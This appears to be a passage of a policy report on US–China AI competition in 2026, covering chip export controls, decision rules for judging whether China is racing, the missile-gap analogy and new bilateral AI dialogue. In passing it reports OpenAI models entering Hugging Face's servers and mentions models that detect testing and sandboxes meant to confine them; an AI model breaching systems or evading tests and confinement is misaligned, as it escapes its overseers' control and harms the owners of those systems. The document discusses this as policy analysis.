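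### When Washington loosens its controls

The United States has loosened its chip export controls twice since the middle of 2025, and both times China put up barriers of its own, which suggests that a lack of chips is not all that holds it back. Chinese regulators questioned the security of the H20 chip within weeks of its return to the Chinese market. After President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, Chinese officials waited seven months before telling companies they could buy some.

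For much of 2026, the best Chinese models were only a few months behind the best public American ones. In a race that close, seven months is a very long time to go without buying good chips that are available. In May, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company had still not earned anything from the H200 in China.

By July Beijing was relenting, apparently because demand for AI processors was soaring. The analysts Feng quotes thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Both the delay and the concession fit a government that is hedging, because one racing to superintelligence would not have waited, and one that put applications first would have had less reason to care about frontier training in particular.

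Washington has never offered China its best chips, though. The H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell, and American officials attached conditions to its sale that they could change at any time. A country racing to superintelligence might refuse the H200 on those terms but still accept better chips or more reliable terms.

Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping the chips shouldn't count as another refusal by Beijing. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter before it stopped, according to AsiaOne. Kress did not say why it had stopped or whether the halt would be permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

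The hedger hypothesis fits these tests best, but almost any mixed record would seem to fit it, because a hedger does a bit of everything. The application-first and constrained-racer hypotheses make predictions that could more easily turn out wrong, so their correct predictions are stronger evidence. The application-first hypothesis correctly predicted the early local spending and Hangzhou's rewards, and its main difficulty is explaining the priority given to training in July. The constrained-racer hypothesis fits worst, at least in the version where the leaders expect a short race.

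### Aims, abilities and future aims

What China wants can differ from what it can do, though the two are easily confused. DeepSeek or Moonshot could build a dangerously capable model even if the Politburo never asked for one. The Politburo could also badly want superintelligence and fail to get it because Huawei ran out of memory chips. ChinaTalk deliberately limited its debate to intentions and left out whether Beijing could reach AGI through innovation or espionage.

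Present aims are also a poor guide to future ones. In DigiChina's forum, the writer Johanna Costigan notes that general AI appears in the Five-Year Plan but not in the government's work report for 2026. She infers that officials consider it a worthwhile longer-term goal but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. If so, their priorities depend partly on forecasts about AI, which have changed quickly.

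The companies' expectations may be changing first. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI firms are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to match people soon but don't expect superintelligence. He adds that these views can change quickly. Zhipu already wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

### The fast follower

Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, says in DigiChina's forum that many people see China's AI companies as fast followers, which let others pay to find out what works and then copy it quickly and cheaply. On this view, Beijing has little reason to join a race, because American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on finding new methods, Chinese companies reproduce many of the results months later, and China concentrates on using them.

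Following can still be an ambitious strategy. American Affairs argues that China became an industrial rival to the United States by selling good-enough products at very low prices. Chorzempa also notes that the Five-Year Plan doesn't suggest China is content to follow. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, and refers to winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

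The strategy works only if the follower makes better use of the technology than the leader does, and it isn't clear that China will. CSIS cites surveys with mixed results. McKinsey found that 56 per cent of organisations in Greater China used AI commercially, compared with 57 per cent in North America. Microsoft found that 15 per cent of China's working-age population used AI, compared with 26 per cent of America's. China is far ahead in factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States.

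A government can also be content to follow only as long as it expects to keep up by copying the leader. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, Chinese developers could no longer study or distil them. And if AI systems began to improve themselves as fast as the dominance doctrine predicts, a lag of a few months might grow too quickly for copying to close it.

### A cheap option to race later

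China's policy may have given it something like a financial option on superintelligence, in that it could pursue the technology later without being committed to doing so. This could matter more than what its leaders want today.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an all-in race costs 100 units and that superintelligence is worth 1,000 to whoever gets it first, but only if it turns out to be possible and decisive. A government that races now is certain to win this prize if it is real. A government that hedges spends 10 units to keep its laboratories, power supply and chip industry in good shape. It later learns whether the prize is real, and can then spend another 100 on a late race with a 60 per cent chance of winning. The table shows the average result of each policy for different government estimates of the chance that the prize is real.

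| Chance that the prize is real | Ignore it | Keep the option | Race now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −5 | −90 |
| 10% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 140 | 200 |

With these numbers, a government should ignore superintelligence if it puts the chance below 2 per cent, keep the option open between 2 and 18 per cent, and race above 18 per cent. The three hypotheses could therefore describe one government with the same values at three levels of confidence, and a hedger could become a racer just by growing somewhat more confident.

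The option to race later is worth having only if a latecomer still has a good enough chance of winning. If that chance fell from 60 to 20 per cent, keeping the option would never be the best choice, and the government would do better either to ignore the prize or to race immediately.

Beijing already has several things it would need if it decided to race later, including companies close to the frontier, a fast-growing electricity supply and a register of most of the country's computing power. It still lacks enough good chips. Limiting H200 imports makes it harder to start racing in the next few years, because a sudden national effort would begin with fewer chips. The limits might make it easier in the 2030s, if the protected market helps Chinese chipmakers catch up.

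## What follows if either government misreads the other?

A government's decision to race depends partly on whether it thinks its rival is racing, and neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure whether the other is. American officials could think China is racing when it isn't, or fail to notice if it is. Chinese officials could make the same mistakes about the United States.

### A false alarm

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, titled his 2025 paper on the supposed race *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the story of a race does harm whether or not anyone in Beijing is racing. If Americans believe they must win or face disaster from unsafe Chinese AGI, almost any safety rule that slows American companies looks too risky. And if they believe the winner takes everything, they have little reason to discuss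 safety with China.

They say some of this harm has already happened. The international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Yet in February 2025 Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to those institutes and proposed international cooperation on serious AI risks.

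Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race that Washington might help to start. The first is that the United States could lose. The second is that the race could lead to war, partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also strike first if it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from finding them, but a mistaken fear could still make a government quick to shoot in a crisis. The third danger is that both countries cut corners on safety and lose control of the AI they build.

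American controls have also harmed diplomacy, according to Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the controls began as a narrow security tool and now cover chips, lithography, design software, memory, chemicals and advanced models. In his view, this has alienated chip companies in allied countries and closed channels that the two governments need to discuss safety.

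Belief in a race to superintelligence is not the only cause of these harms. The US government would have military reasons to restrict chip sales even if nobody expected superintelligence, and American companies would lobby against regulation even if they had no Chinese rivals.

### A missed race

Leopold Aschenbrenner puts the opposite worry most strongly, writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). His best argument for keeping a lead is that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a dangerous system and still finish first, whereas a country two months ahead would have to choose between fixing the system and winning.

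Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a version of this view. In a September 2026 essay, he called on AI companies to slow down and urged Washington to tighten its chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

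Failing to recognize a race could also leave a dangerous system unchecked. If American officials thought a Chinese laboratory was only building software for factories, they would have no reason to ask how it keeps its models under control, and the laboratory might not be asking either. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and that they should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). He may be right that they cannot perceive them, since their models have been weaker. But a laboratory that first encounters these risks while working at full speed will have little time to deal with them.

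How much a government would lose by missing a race depends mostly on whether the winner could dominate everyone else. Graylin doubts it could, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He adds that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, so a lead of a few months might disappear before the armed forces could use it. This is a good point about ordinary military software, but it is weaker against the dominance doctrine, because a government that believed it had a decisive weapon would probably skip the usual certification.

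### Race claims in Washington in 2026

The September calls for a slowdown followed several accidents with AI agents and the public resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. President Trump dismissed fears about human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Rendall and colleagues also quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

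On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its competitive edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for what they build, but also thought staying ahead of China was important. Qi reports both remarks, citing Reuters.

Johnson's argument requires only ordinary competition, in which Chinese companies would gain customers if American companies stopped work. That is a real drawback of a moratorium, but it would not justify giving up safety rules as a race for world domination might. Amodei also pointed to China when he argued for slowing down and for tighter chip controls. So a politician's view of China's intentions doesn't determine what he or she thinks American companies should be allowed to do.

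### A decision rule

If both errors are possible, how likely does a Chinese race have to be before Washington should act as if there is one? Suppose that missing a real race costs four times as much as a false alarm, and call the probability of a race *p*. Acting pays when the expected cost of a missed race is larger than the expected cost of a false alarm:

4 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/5, or 20 per cent

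The threshold falls quickly as missing a race gets more expensive.

| Cost of missing a race, compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability of a race is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as much | 20% |
| 10 times as much | 9% |
| 100 times as much | 1% |

An official who sees a 12 per cent chance that China is racing should hold back if missing a real race would be four times as bad as a false alarm, but act if it would be ten times as bad. Two officials can therefore agree about China and still disagree about policy. If missing a race would be a hundred times as bad, even a chance of about 1 per cent is enough to justify racing, which is why talk of national survival is so persuasive. But a ratio that high leaves out the possibility that a false alarm starts a race in which both sides lose control of their AI, which could also be a catastrophe.

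### Why the rule can fail

Chinese leaders watch what Washington does, so American policy could change *p*. The rule ignores this and treats *p* as a fixed fact about China. To see how much this matters, we use invented numbers for how bad each of the four possible outcomes would be.

| | China does not race | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0 | 7 |
| United States acts as if there is a race | 1 | 3 |

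A false alarm still means a loss of 1, and a missed race still means a loss 4 greater than if the United States had been ready for it. The threshold therefore stays at 20 per cent, as long as American policy has no effect on China.

Suppose the chance that China races is 30 per cent if the United States holds back. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. If acting leaves the chance at 30 per cent, its expected loss is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so the United States should act. But if acting frightens Beijing and raises the chance to 60 per cent, its expected loss is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so the United States should hold back. Under the simple rule, it would have acted in both cases.

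| Chance of a Chinese race if the United States holds back | Acting pays only if it keeps the chance below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 38% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 40% | 90% |
| Above 43% | Acting pays even if it makes a race certain |

Acting could also make a race less likely. If a show of strength convinced Beijing that it couldn't win, and cut the chance of a race from 18 to 10 per cent, acting would be worthwhile even though 18 per cent is below the threshold. Supporters of chip controls can make this argument, since a country without chips has less reason to race.

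Four years of American chip controls have pushed China towards making its own chips, but have not produced an all-in race so far. The controls may therefore be less provocative than their critics fear. An openly declared American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a much stronger signal, and nobody knows how Beijing would respond to it.

### Does it matter what the other side is doing?

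The contest is often modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of this case for racing, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. By racing, the United States gets 4 points instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. In this model, it should race in either case, so misreading China's plans would not lead it to a worse choice.

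They reject this model because it leaves out the dangers of racing. If these dangers take 1.5 points from any country that races, racing alone is worth 2.5 points, less than the 3 for mutual restraint. Racing when the other country also races is worth 0.5, still more than the 0 for holding back. Each country now wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, two governments that would both prefer restraint can end up racing just because each expects the other to.

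Graylin also prefers the stag hunt, but he applies it oddly. He says the United States is pursuing the stag, superintelligence, alone, while China catches hares by putting AI to use. In the original story one hunter can't catch a stag, but one country might well be able to build superintelligence. An agreement not to rush probably does require both countries.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American leaders believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The main forecasts came from National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgments of the American intelligence agencies.

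| Date | Estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Forecast for mid-1958 to mid-1959 | Up to 10 prototypes |
| August 1958 | Forecast for 1960 | 100 |
| August 1958 | Forecast for 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 |
| September 1961 | Estimate after satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |
| 1961 | Actual number, as historians now believe | About 4 |

The 1958 forecast estimated what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians and journalists treated it as a prediction of what the Soviet Union would do. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Readers of *Situational Awareness* often make the same mistake about China.

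John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and, as president, sped up the American missile programmes. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That year Robert McNamara, defence secretary since Kennedy took office, admitted that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The false alarm about a missile gap was only one cause of the build-up. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also gave Moscow a reason to build, and the American armed forces wanted missiles anyway.

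American analysts then made the opposite mistake. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the forecasts of the 1960s with what the Soviet Union had built, and found that the forecasts had repeatedly been too low. The two mistakes suggest that an estimate of what a rival could build is a poor guide to what it is building, and can be too high or too low. They don't justify assuming that a rival is doing less than it seems.

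Satellites corrected the error around 1961 because launch sites for early ICBMs were large and easy to recognise. It is much harder to tell from a photograph what the chips in a data centre are doing. American policy may also be making China's chips harder to count, since it pushes China away from legal imports, which are the easiest to track.

### How Chinese commentators read the calls to slow down

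When more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked Washington in July 2026 to help pace the industry, Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). In September, after Amodei's essay, experts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* said the proposal was meant to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

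This reading has some basis, because Amodei's essay asked for new restrictions on China alongside restraint at home. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he wanted to protect an American lead. He has said openly that China should not become the dominant power in AI.

But Ma's prediction has not held up well. In essays published on 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman said their companies had slowed some of their work. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so that it could strengthen the security around its models, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Altman said OpenAI's slowdown came "at a real competitive cost". Beijing can't easily check either statement, and six weeks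 is a short delay, but companies that only wanted their rivals to slow down would have no reason to slow their own work.

Trump also suspected a trick. He saw the slowdown as a plan to help China, while Chinese commentators saw it as a plan to hold China back, so at least one of these suspicions must be wrong.

In 2023 several Chinese AI experts backed one such proposal, an open letter calling for a pause in developing AI more advanced than GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Since then Chinese companies have moved much closer to the frontier and American controls have become much tighter. Either change could make a pause look less neutral.

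The most senior reply came from Gao Wen, the laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI and who sits on a national advisory committee on the subject. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by Faisal. Gao was arguing against broad limits, but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design or change their own goals, which are the systems that worry Amodei most. An American looking for proof of a race might still seize on his phrase about development.

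Other speakers were even closer to the American position. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set for it. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. But he also called for mandatory reporting of accidents and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

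Beijing could take American talk of winning as proof that the US government has an all-in programme, and start its own in reply. That would be a more dangerous mistake than distrusting Amodei. Congress has not funded the Manhattan Project that its advisory commission proposed in 2024, but a Chinese analyst who reads only the commission's report and Trump's slogans could easily conclude that it has.

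### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. On the morning of 24 September, during the Washington visit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

By the end of the visit they had nevertheless agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House recorded this in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight.

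| | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including chatbots. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the name, but China's official English text does not use it. The new name could be misread in the same way as 通用人工智能. A Chinese official who reads that Washington wants to lead the world in "super intelligence" could mistake an ordinary statement about the AI industry for the announcement of a race to superintelligence.

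China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

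The agreement in Shenzhen on 19 November is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua reports no joint decision on AI. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on minimum guardrails but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation. Three days earlier, his government had announced its new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

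The promised November dialogue may not have taken place. According to Kanchwala, Bessent, who had pushed for the incident channel, does not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Shenzhen. Kanchwala described the status of both the dialogue and the channel in early December as unclear.

### What could reduce misreading

Dialogue is the easiest step and can clear up honest misunderstandings. American officials could ask what "explore development paths" for general AI means in the Five-Year Plan, and Chinese officials could ask whether "super intelligence" means anything more than AI. At a Brookings discussion in October, Kyle Chan said official talks mattered because they show that China's top leaders have approved the subject. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan suggested technical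 exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to evaluate models that can tell when someone is testing them, and how to build "sandboxes" that really confine them. Such exchanges would make both countries' AI safer even if the two countries were racing.

But talks can't do much to expose deception. A government racing in secret would deny it as firmly as one that wasn't, so a denial should hardly change anyone's mind.

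Notification would help keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 had entered a Chinese bank's instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the US government was responsible. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to warn each other about nuclear accidents for much the same reason.

The new channel can't do this job until the governments decide what to report. Berkowitz notes that they have not said which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. Gong suggests that they start by agreeing on a definition of an AI accident. Chan would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information, including already public cases, and add more as trust grows. Chan's approach is probably realistic, though sharing public cases would mostly test whether the other side responds.

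Incident reports would reveal little about whether either country was racing, but advance notice of very large training runs would reveal more. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, to notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles. But unannounced training runs, unlike missile launches, are not easy to detect, so a government could break such an agreement without much risk of being caught.

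Verification would therefore be the most valuable step and the hardest. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a large data centre has, who uses them and roughly how much computing goes into one model. Neither government is likely to allow such inspections soon. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control is not yet a suitable framework for AI, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

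Each government can take steps that make sense whether or not its rival is racing. Better security at American laboratories is probably the best example. If China were racing, it would protect an American lead. If China were not, it would still make theft and accidents less likely, without giving Beijing a new reason to start racing.
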